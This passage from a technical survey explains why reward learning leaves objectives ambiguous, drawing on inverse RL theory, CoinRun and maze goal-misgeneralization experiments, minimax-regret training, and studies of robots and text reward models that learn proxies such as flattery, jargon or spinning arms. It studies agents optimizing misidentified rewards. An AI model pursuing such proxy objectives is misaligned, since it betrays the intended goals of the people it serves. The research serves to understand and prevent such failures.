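Many other changes to the reward keep the same policies optimal only as long as the environment works as it did in training. Suppose the agent could also go to a state D in training. One objective gives 0 at A, 0.4 at D and 1 at B, and another gives 0 at A, 0.9 at D and 1 at B. B is best under both. If the route to B later starts leading to A half the time, trying for B is worth 0.5 on average, which is better than D under the first objective and worse under the second. The objectives then diverge even though the agent visited every state involved.

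Skalse and colleagues describe the general form of such changes, which they call *optimality-preserving transformations*. A transformation of this kind gives each state s any number Ψ(s) as its new value. It then sets the rewards so that the expected value of the reward plus γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for every action that was best before, and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. The same actions therefore remain best. But the expectation uses the training environment's transition probabilities, so those actions may not remain best under different ones.

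Their other example is *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose a jump lands on a ledge or in a pit with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 3 for the ledge and −1 for the pit. The expected reward of jumping is 1 under both. If the ledge later breaks and every jump ends in the pit, jumping earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second, so an agent that could stand still for a reward of 0 should jump under the first but not the second.

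Even a slight change in the environment can make reward functions that matched in training diverge. If the probability of reaching the ledge rises from 50% to 51%, a function that gives −5,049 for the ledge and 5,051 for the pit has an expected reward of 1 before the change and −100 after it. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every state and action whose outcome probabilities change, a suitable redistribution can produce any expected reward in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action, because redistribution has no effect when they depend only on the state and the action. A limit on the size of rewards would also rule out values as large as those in the example.

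### How richer data narrow the ambiguity

A learner can also get evidence from sources other than behaviour and reward values. Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to what the learner would observe with unlimited data. If R* is the true reward function, the learner cannot distinguish it from any R with f(R) = f(R*). This ambiguity is harmless for a particular use, such as computing a best policy, if all these reward functions give the same result.

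Imperfect behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the best expected return after that action and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. If β = 1 and the agent goes to B 73% of the time, r(B) − r(A) must be about 1, which narrows the possible reward functions from a half-space to a plane.

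| What the learner observes, without limit | Changes to the reward that remain undetectable |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Every optimality-preserving transformation |
| Boltzmann-rational choices in every state | Shaping and S′-redistribution |
| The return of every complete episode | Shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards on transitions the agent can never reach |
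| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards on transitions the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | Rewards on impossible transitions |

In the last two rows, a person repeatedly judges which of two episodes, or parts of episodes, is better, and makes more mistakes when the two returns are close. The learner can therefore infer how far apart the returns are from how often the person makes mistakes. If the person never made mistakes, the learner could infer only the order of the returns, so in some environments it could not tell whether three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 100. That difference matters if the agent has to choose between getting the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two.

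The table assumes that the learner knows exactly how people's choices depend on their objectives. With the wrong β, the learner would infer the wrong difference between A and B from the same 73%. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

Skalse and colleagues find that most of these sources provide enough information to compute an optimal policy when the environment stays fixed. Noiseless comparisons of parts of episodes are an exception in some environments. When the environment changes, any source that leaves S′-redistribution undetected is too ambiguous to guarantee good behaviour. This includes Boltzmann-rational choices, even though they are sufficient in the original environment.

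Combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each rules out something that the other does not. But Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity within a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments instead. In the example with A, B and C, unlimited comparisons between A and B do not constrain r(C), while a single choice between B and C begins to constrain it.

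## How does the set shrink as training covers more situations?

Adding data can only shrink the version space or leave it unchanged. If D is the data so far and E is the data from a new situation, an objective fits all the data exactly when it fits both parts, so

V(D and E) = V(D) ∩ V(E),

where ∩ means "the objectives that belong to both sets". Among the coloured objects, the yellow round one on the left removed four of the seven remaining conjunctions, while a repeat of an earlier example would have removed none.

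The number of situations is therefore a poor measure of coverage. The agent learned to handle obstacles from CoinRun's varied level layouts, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so the layouts did not help distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end. Whether a level helps depends on which two objectives we want to tell apart.

### Distinguishing levels

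Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, classify levels relative to one intended objective and one proxy. A level specifies everything that can vary in the environment, such as the walls of a maze and the positions of its contents. The policy can depend on the level, so an agent can behave differently in each one.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy on that level is also optimal for the intended objective. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls more than C short of the best return under the intended objective. The paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", because other proxy-optimal policies may not fall short.

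Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for reaching the top left corner for the first time. If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route is the same for both, and the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is somewhere else, 20 steps from the mouse, the best return from the cheese with γ = 0.999 is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A policy that goes to the corner and stays there is optimal for the proxy but gets no reward for the cheese, so the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.98.

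Moving the cheese does not always make a level distinguishing. If walls keep the mouse from reaching the cheese, every policy earns zero under the intended objective and is therefore optimal, so the level is non-distinguishing. If walls keep the mouse from reaching the corner instead, every policy is optimal for the proxy, including those that avoid the cheese, so the level is distinguishing.

When C = 0, every level belongs to one of the two classes. A larger C leaves some levels in neither class, because pursuing the proxy there loses some reward, but never more than C.

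A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is an increase in the probability of distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. The original CoinRun training had α = 0, and the test levels with randomly placed coins had β close to 1.

### Why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough

Training usually aims for high average return and stops before reaching the maximum, so a single distinguishing level may not expose an agent that pursues the proxy. One such level could be enough if training required the best behaviour in every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this shortfall by letting training end with any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. They scale rewards so that every return lies between 0 and 1.

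The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is fully optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best return under the intended objective.

The proof constructs a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level. In each C-distinguishing level, the policy follows a proxy-optimal behaviour that loses more than C on the intended objective. During training, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, because any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended objective. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and these levels have total probability α, so its average loss is at most α and therefore within ε. In deployment, the distinguishing levels have probability β, so it loses more than βC on average.

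With ε = 0.02, α = 0.01, C = 0.5 and β = 1, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training, half the tolerance, but more than 0.5 in deployment. Training on more levels from the same generator does not help, because 2,000 distinguishing levels among 200,000 contribute as much to the average loss as 1,000 among 100,000.

The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary for a policy to stay within the tolerance. A policy that loses 0.6 in every distinguishing level stays within it until α passes about 3.3%, since 0.033 × 0.6 is about 0.02. At α = 4%, any policy that loses more than 0.5 in every distinguishing level exceeds the tolerance, but a policy that fails in only some of them may still pass.

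The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the model. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues found that a small α can be enough in practice. Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and rarer still when more levels did. They did not test positive shares below 2%.

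They also trained agents in mazes with the cheese placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner. As the region grew, the agents performed better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Such training eliminates "go to the exact corner" but leaves other objectives in the version space, such as "reach the cheese if it is in the region, and otherwise go to the corner", which produces the right behaviour in every training maze.

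### Low average error and high regret

The same averaging causes trouble when a learner estimates a reward function from data and then optimizes it. Suppose an agent can go to A, B or C, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. C makes up 0.1% of the data, and A and B share the rest equally. The learned function is right about A and B but assigns 2 to C. Its average error on the data is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. An agent that maximizes the learned reward goes to C every time and earns 0, so its regret is 1, the largest possible here.

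Fluri and co-authors study this *error-regret mismatch* in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. It arises because the average error is weighted by how often each situation occurs in the training data, and the new policy can encounter those situations at different rates.

For a single choice like this one, we can calculate how much coverage would prevent the mismatch. Let e be the average error, and let every option make up at least a share p of the data. The agent chooses a worse option only if the learned function overrates that option, underrates the best one, or both. The sizes of these two errors add up to at most e/p, and so the regret can't exceed e/p. In the example, e/p is 0.002/0.001 = 2, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be 0.0001 or less. However small the average error is, a rare enough option can make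 the guarantee useless, and there is no guarantee if some option never appears in the data.

### Training on the worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replacing average return with *minimax expected regret*. Under this criterion, the best policy has the lowest expected regret on whichever distribution of levels is worst for it. During training, a second program, the adversary, selects levels where the current policy has high regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are levels with the cheese away from the corner, and the adversary can fill training with them even if the original generator rarely produces them.

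Their second theorem states that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is within ε of the best return in deployment. Since a policy can depend on the level, some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret on every distribution. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε on any distribution, including the one in deployment. With ε = 0.02, the loss in deployment is at most 0.02, compared with more than 0.5 for the policy in the first theorem. That policy fails the new criterion because the adversary can give it only distinguishing levels.

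The designer does not have to know the proxy or recognise the distinguishing levels. But the theorem needs several other assumptions:

- The adversary can choose from all the levels that may occur in deployment, including the distinguishing ones.
- The reward is correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases, and an adversary that concentrates on them would then reinforce the mistake.
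- The adversary finds the levels with the highest regret. If it can miss the maximum by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.
- The agent can tell which level it is in.

A further theorem covers agents that cannot observe everything. Suppose two levels look identical, but a reward of 1 is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. Every policy has an average regret of at least 0.5 on an even mixture of the two, so its worst-case regret is also at least 0.5. The criterion then does not favor reducing regret below 0.5 in other levels, even where the agent could reach zero. In deployment on those levels, the guarantee becomes 0.5 + ε, which does not exclude an agent that pursues the proxy with a regret of 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the criterion could fix this.

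It also matters that the adversary maximises regret instead of minimising return. An adversary that minimises return can choose mazes where the cheese is unreachable. Every policy then has the same worst-case return of zero, so the agent has no incentive to improve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training methods based on minimising return, the agents did not become capable in any levels.

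### Three experiments in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two criteria in three kinds of maze on a 13 by 13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training generator from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

The baseline was *domain randomization*, which draws new levels from the fixed generator throughout training. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that the baseline needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

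| Environment | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the third environment, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The proxy also rewards collecting keys. When chests are plentiful, the two objectives lead to similar behaviour. When keys are plentiful, the proxy leads the agent to take long detours for keys it cannot use. The classification of levels is only approximate here because it ignores the arrangement of objects.

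Agents that failed on the distinguishing levels were still capable. They earned high returns in the usual levels, and in the distinguishing ones they reliably reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. But the thresholds depend on details of the set-up. In the dish environment, for example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately encoded the dish six times and the cheese once in the agent's input to encourage the proxy. Much longer training made domain randomization slightly more robust in this environment.

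They tested two kinds of adversary. *Robust prioritized level replay* samples levels from the same generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and trains the agent on a stored collection of those with the highest estimates. *ACCEL* does the same and adds edited copies of the levels it trains on. In the main experiments, the edits could change the walls or the mouse's starting position but could not separate the cheese from the corner. ACCEL could therefore create distinguishing levels only by editing ones it had already found.

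Both adversaries usually increased the share of distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization in many cases where domain randomization did not. In the corner environment, both succeeded with a share of 1%. With either adversary, a training run there took about 80 minutes instead of 40. Some of the resulting agents still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

The main difficulty was estimating regret, which depends on the best possible return in each level. That return is usually unknown, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two estimates. The first came from a program that solved each maze exactly. With it, ACCEL was robust in all three environments at every positive share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. The second used the highest return the agent had earned in each level.

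This second estimate failed in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom earns a high return there by chance. If the most it has ever opened in a level is one of three chests, and it still opens one, the estimated regret is zero even though the true regret may be large, so the adversary tends to choose other levels.

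When the generator produced no distinguishing levels (α = 0), neither level replay nor ACCEL with its restricted edits had any to select. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed edits that could move the cheese to a random place or change the numbers of keys and chests. This version of ACCEL filled its collection with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0.

### Choosing environments to identify a reward

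A learner that infers an agent's objective from its behaviour can also choose the situations in which it observes the agent. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who places an agent in a series of environments, observes its optimal policy in each, and keeps only the reward functions that fit every policy. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity, such as a change of scale or a constant added to every reward, is harmless, and no experiment can remove it. *Experimental* ambiguity remains when two objectives both fit the behaviour in every environment tried so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

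In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square y is too, but less so. Adding walls that make x much farther away than y can show which is true. Suppose x is now 11 steps away and y is 4, the agent stays wherever it arrives, and other squares give no reward. If the agent goes to y, then r(y) must be at least γ⁷ times r(x), which is 21% of r(x) for γ = 0.8.

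If the experimenter can create any transitions between the states, the reward function can be found in two stages:

1. Pair up the states, and in each pair let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state. Its choices show which state in each pair is better. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state overall, and repeating it with the losers finds the worst.
2. For every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability q and to the worst with probability 1 − q. If it stays, the state is worth at least as much as the gamble. Adjusting q by halves then narrows down the value of the state.

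Suppose the best state, B, has a reward of 1, the worst state, A, has a reward of 0, and the reward of a third state, r(C), is unknown. If an agent prefers C to a gamble with equal chances of A and B, r(C) is at least 0.5. If it then prefers a gamble with a 75% chance of B to C, r(C) is between 0.5 and 0.75. Ten such choices narrow the range to less than 0.001. One environment can contain a separate choice for every state, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven for the gambles.

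The method assumes that the agent behaves optimally and is not indifferent to everything, because an indifferent agent can look like it is pursuing some other objective.

Real experimenters have fewer options, so Amin and Singh propose that they always choose the environment guaranteed to remove the largest volume from the version space, whatever the agent does there. This greedy rule works well because returns diminish. An observation that rules out an objective in a small version space would also rule it out in any larger one containing that space, so waiting to use an environment never makes it more valuable. If the best possible strategy uses n environments, the greedy rule needs at most n ln(V/ε) to come within ε of removing as much volume, where V is the initial volume. For n = 5 and ε equal to 1% of V, that is 24 environments.

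Amin and Singh tested an approximate version on simulated agents in 10 by 10 mazes. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, and the experimenter could change only the walls. After a single maze, even the best method's estimate was off by more than 5 for at least one square. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after only 16 mazes. The random methods seemed to stop improving, and Amin and Singh suggest that the kinds of mazes they typically produced may have had no more information to provide.

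Observing an agent in different environments also narrows the set of possible reward functions when its behaviour is partly random. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that receive a bonus for keeping their actions varied, so their action probabilities carry information about rewards. One environment still leaves many reward functions possible, but two sufficiently different ones can determine the reward function up to a constant. Observing the agent under two different discount factors can do the same.

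If the learner can't choose its situations, it may never identify the objective. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let an arbitrary process choose a sequence of tasks. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and a person demonstrates the best policy whenever the proposal is more than ε worse. If the same task keeps coming up, one demonstration is enough for the learner to act well from then on, so it gets no more demonstrations that could resolve the remaining ambiguity about the objective.

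The learner may make a mistake on an unfamiliar task, but each mistake shrinks the set. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains all the reward functions still possible, and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses what remains in a new one. With ten unknown reward values, the new ellipsoid has at least 4% less volume. With d unknown values, the number of mistakes grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), even if the tasks are chosen to cause as many as possible. This bound holds only if a person notices and corrects every serious mistake, and it does not limit the harm from any one mistake.

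### Situations that a designer cannot stage

A designer cannot shrink the version space any further after trying every available environment. For example, an experimenter who can only build walls cannot give the agent an action that moves it straight from the bottom corner of a maze to the top, so the experimenter cannot distinguish objectives that differ only in mazes with that action.

Minimax regret has the same limit, since its guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, designers may need other assumptions, such as that the agent can consult an expert in unfamiliar situations.

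Some ambiguity can remain even if a simulator lets a designer put the coin anywhere. The objective "reach the coin in simulated levels and the end of the level in all others" leads to the intended behaviour in every simulated level. If the hypothesis class contains this objective, no set of simulated levels can rule it out.

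## What happens when features are correlated in training?

In every CoinRun training level, the coin and the end of the level were in the same place. To calculate what such a correlation leaves open, we can describe states by *features*, measurable properties such as whether the agent has reached a coin, and assume that reward is linear in them:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

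Here φ(s) lists the k features of state s, and w lists their weights. We assume the features are known, so an objective is a list of weights, and the version space is a set of points in k-dimensional space.

### Exact reward labels

Suppose the learner receives the exact reward in every training state. The features of these states form the rows of a matrix Φ, and their rewards form a vector r. Weights w fit the data if Φw = r. If w* is one solution, then w is also a solution exactly when Φ(w − w*) = 0. These differences form the *null space* of Φ, which contains every change to the weights that leaves the predicted training rewards unchanged. The version space is therefore w* plus the null space.

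Training determines the reward of a new state only if its feature list lies in the *row space*, meaning it is a sum of multiples of the rows of Φ. If φ(s) = c₁φ(s₁) + c₂φ(s₂) + …, then R(s) = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … under all consistent weights. Otherwise, φ(s) has a non-zero part u that is perpendicular to every row. For any number c, adding cu to the weights changes no training reward but adds c|u|² to the reward of s, so the reward of s can take any value.

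In the coin example, let the features be (coin, end), each 1 or 0. Training contains only (1, 1) with reward 1 and (0, 0) with reward 0. Any weights fit (0, 0), but (1, 1) requires w₁ + w₂ = 1.

| Weights (coin, end) | Coin at the end | Coin alone | End alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−4, 5) | 1 | −4 | 5 |

A coin away from the end can have any value. But the last two columns always add up to 1, so one labelled example of a coin alone would determine both weights.

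The number of independent rows, or *rank*, therefore matters more than the number of examples. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use this to design short tests of whether a robot's objective agrees with a person's. If the robot's reward is linear in known features, the test needs its reward in only as many states as the rank of Φ, which is at most k. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) proves the corresponding limit for tasks with several steps, where rewards in the states a policy visits carry no information about the part of the weights perpendicular to those states' features.

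Training an agent can leave similar freedom. Brown and Young modelled the preferences of their maze agents with ten weights. In their model, training to convergence on one goal object moves the weights until that object has a certain value. This imposes one equation and leaves nine directions free, and the final weights depend partly on the initial ones.

Whole-policy returns are also linear in the rewards, so the same counting applies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers reward functions that assign a separate number to every possible transition. With 10 states and 4 actions, such a function has 400 numbers, but the returns of all policies together give at most 31 independent equations. This leaves at least 369 dimensions undetermined, which correspond to shaping and S′-redistribution.

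Restricting the reward to a short list of known features can remove this ambiguity. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a 400-state model of a firm's investment decisions, where the reward is linear in three features: sales, existing capital and new investment. A rank test confirms that experts' behaviour identifies the reward function exactly.

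### Comparisons

When a person prefers one outcome to another, the learner finds out only that w·d ≥ 0, where d is the preferred outcome's features minus the other's. For whole episodes, the features are discounted totals. Ng and Russell's conditions for an optimal policy also take this form when the reward is linear, so what follows also applies to learning from behaviour.

Suppose training supplies the differences d₁, d₂ and so on, and we want to know about a new comparison with difference x. By Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, all consistent weights give w·x ≥ 0 exactly when

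x = λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + …, with every λ at least zero.

If x has this form, w·x is a sum of nonnegative terms. If it does not, x lies outside the cone that these combinations form, and a flat boundary through the origin separates the two. The vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing toward the cone's side, gives weights that fit every training comparison but make w·x negative. The training comparisons therefore determine the result of the new one, up to ties, exactly when x or −x lies in the cone.

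Suppose a person prefers a coin at the end to neither, so d₁ = (1, 1). This preference doesn't settle whether a coin alone is better than neither. That difference is (1, 0), which is not a multiple of d₁, and the weights (−4, 5) fit the data but rank the coin alone below neither. If the person also prefers a coin alone to the end alone, this adds d₂ = (1, −1). Then (1, 0) = ½d₁ + ½d₂, so the coin alone must be at least as good as neither, even though nobody compared them.

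The value of the end by itself remains undetermined because (0, 1) = ½d₁ − ½d₂ has a negative coefficient, so the weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both fit. Exact reward differences for the same two pairs would have determined both weights.

Farkas' lemma also implies that a comparison is redundant if it lies in the cone of the others. Brown and colleagues remove such comparisons by linear programming. In a driving simulation with a synthetic person, they reduced one set of 100 comparisons to six, which still classified every reward function in their evaluation correctly.

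### Nearly perfect correlation

Training data often include a few exceptions to a correlation. Suppose the intended weights are (1, 0), and a share α of the examples contain a coin without the end or the end without a coin. Consider the weights

w = (1 − t, t),

so that t = 0 is the intended objective and t = 1 is the pure proxy. These weights are exactly right when the coin and the end occur together. They give 1 − t instead of 1 for a coin alone, and t instead of 0 for the end alone, so the error is t in both cases. The mean squared error over the training data is αt². If training can stop at any weights with a mean squared error of at most ε, it allows

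|t| ≤ √(ε/α).

With ε = 0.0025, a share of 1% allows t = 0.5, where the agent values a coin and the end equally. A share of 0.25% allows t = 1, so the agent may ignore coins entirely. Keeping t to 0.1 or less at the same tolerance requires a share of at least 25%.

For any number of features, the mean squared error is (w − w*)ᵀM(w − w*), where w* is the intended weights and M is the average of φφᵀ over the training data. M equals the covariance matrix of the features if each feature averages zero. Moving the weights a distance δ from w* along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ adds λδ² to the error, so the weights can move up to √(ε/λ) within the tolerance ε, which is farther when λ is smaller.

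Suppose examples with only a coin are as common as examples with only an end, and examples with both are as common as examples with neither. The eigenvalues are then 1 − α/2 in the direction (1, 1) and α/2 in the direction (1, −1). At α = 1%, the two features have a correlation of 0.98, and the weights within the tolerance form an ellipse about 14 times as long as it is wide. As α approaches zero, the ellipse stretches without limit along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1.

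A small error in a feature's weight can matter if the feature takes much larger values after training. If the weight on a robot's speed is wrong by 0.01, the reward is wrong by 0.01 at a speed of 1 and by 1 at a speed of 100.

### Reward misidentification in simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found both problems in their experiments for *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They call it *reward misidentification* when a learned reward function predicts new comparisons from the training distribution well but leads to poor behaviour when an agent optimizes it.

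Their three main tasks were moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get episodes of varying quality, they took a competent policy and replaced some, all or none of its actions with random ones. They then labelled pairs of episodes using the true reward function. The largest training set had 52,326 pairs from 324 episodes, and the smaller ones had 7,140 and 780. A neural network learned a reward function from the pairs, and reinforcement learning trained a policy on it for a million steps. These are the results for the largest set, averaged over three runs:

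| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one, so poor optimization does not explain the failures. In feeding, the failing policy scored 277 and the successful one 124.

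In most training episodes of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let y be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, with negative values in front. The true reward falls as the distance |y| grows, but −|y| and y are equal in front of the face. They have opposite signs past the mouth, so a reward function that uses y instead of −|y| gives a higher reward for moving past the mouth than for feeding the person. Tien and colleagues found that their network had learned a reward of roughly this kind, and the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the head.

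In the reaching task, the network's inputs included *distractors*, features that do not affect the true reward. One was the arm's angular velocity, which had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data. The network learned a small positive weight for it, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Removing all the distractors greatly improved performance in reaching but didn't help in the feeding task, where the true reward depends on the misleading feature.

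Increasing the training data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. In another task, making a simulated cheetah run, the reward functions learned from the two larger datasets rated the good policy about as high as the learned policy, or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

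Validation accuracy did not reliably predict these differences. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preference labels, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. The validation pairs came from the same kinds of episodes as the training pairs, so they could not reveal errors that appear only in other kinds of episodes.

### Recent tests of reward models

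The robot experiments did not control how strongly the features were correlated, so some failures may have had other causes. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) made the correlation perfect. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, that cube's colour was fixed within each task: red for picking and pulling, blue for placing and pushing. They trained reward models on comparisons, usually 1,000 per task, and then swapped the colours. The table gives the accuracy, before and after the swap, of a standard model trained separately on each task.

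| Task | From a description of the state | From images |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98.0% → 54.0% | 83.3% → 16.7% |
| Push | 100% → 98.7% | 100% → 61.0% |
| Place | 100% → 83.0% | 98.0% → 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% → 86.7% | 100% → 5.3% |

An accuracy of 5.3% means the model almost always chose the smaller cube, which now had the larger cube's old colour. But the model that learned to push from state descriptions barely changed under the same perfect correlation, so the correlation alone does not determine which feature a model uses.

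Training one model on all four tasks rules out a general preference for red, since the larger cube is sometimes blue. But the model also receives a description of the task, so the rule "red when picking or pulling, blue when placing or pushing" still fits the training data. With images, training on all four tasks raised the accuracy on pulling after the swap from 5.3% to only 58.7%.

Hwang and colleagues then added a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their method represents the reason as a direction in the model's internal space and trains the model to explain preferences by differences along that direction. In the four-task image experiment, their best version was at least 96% accurate on every task after the swap. In the linear model, such a reason corresponds to fixing the weight on colour at zero, a constraint the comparisons could not supply. Adding comparisons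 was no substitute for giving reasons, since raising the number from 200 to 2,000 per task in a two-task experiment improved the standard model only marginally. However, the reasons were synthetic and always correct, and they did not help in every case. With state descriptions, accuracy on pulling was 86.0% with reasons and 90.7% without.

For reward models that judge text, the correlations are weaker. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training dataset. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers then used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On the jargon pairs, four reward models trained on this dataset disagreed with the majority of three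 human judges more than half the time.

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with people 39.4% of the time. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a model's preference and −0.12 with people's. But a model's preference for a stylistic feature is not always a mistake. The training data favoured list formatting (65.5%) more strongly than jargon, yet the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people tended to prefer the lists too.

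One remedy is to raise α by adding examples in which one feature appears without the other. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labeled worse, and disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also adds pairs that differ only in incidental features and labels them as ties. In the linear model, a tie supplies both d and −d, which forces w·d to equal zero. Together with pairs that differ in a relevant quality, these ties raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%.

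### What linearity leaves out

The linear model is fairly flexible because a feature can be any function of the state, including, as Brown and colleagues point out, one computed by a neural network. But what training can determine about the objective depends on the list of features, and a longer list usually leaves more undetermined.

Suppose we give the coin example a third feature that is 1 only when the coin and the end occur together. Training then requires w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1. An example with the coin alone still determines w₁, but no longer determines the value of the end alone. If every state has its own feature, the row space covers only the training states, and the reward of every other state is undetermined.

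A reward model given too few features may be unable to represent the intended objective. In a variant of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model could observe everything relevant. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information.

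Assuming that reward is linear in the features can also leave only one objective that fits training, even when the designer intended a different one. Suppose the only feature is the number of coins, and training contains levels with no coins, worth 0, and levels with one coin, worth 1. The only weight that fits is 1, which makes a level with ten coins worth 10. A designer who cares only about the first coin wants that level to be worth 1, but no linear function of the number of coins gives 0, 1 and 1 for zero, one and ten coins.

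## How does the learner's representation decide which ambiguities exist?

A version space depends on the hypothesis class as well as the data. An unrestricted class must contain the intended objective, but Mitchell (1980) argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner with no inductive bias cannot generalise.

### Learning without a bias

Suppose the learner allows all 256 ways of marking the eight coloured objects as rewarded or not. Labels for three objects leave 2⁵ = 32 rules. Each remaining rule that marks an unlabelled object, such as the yellow square on the right, as rewarded can be paired with a rule that marks it as unrewarded and is otherwise identical. Both rules fit, because none of the three labels concerns that object. So for each of the five unlabelled objects, 16 rules mark it as rewarded and 16 do not.

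Even after seven labels, two rules remain, and they disagree about the eighth object, so the learner can only repeat the labels it has received. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montanez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) treats machine learning as a kind of search and shows more generally that learning requires bias.

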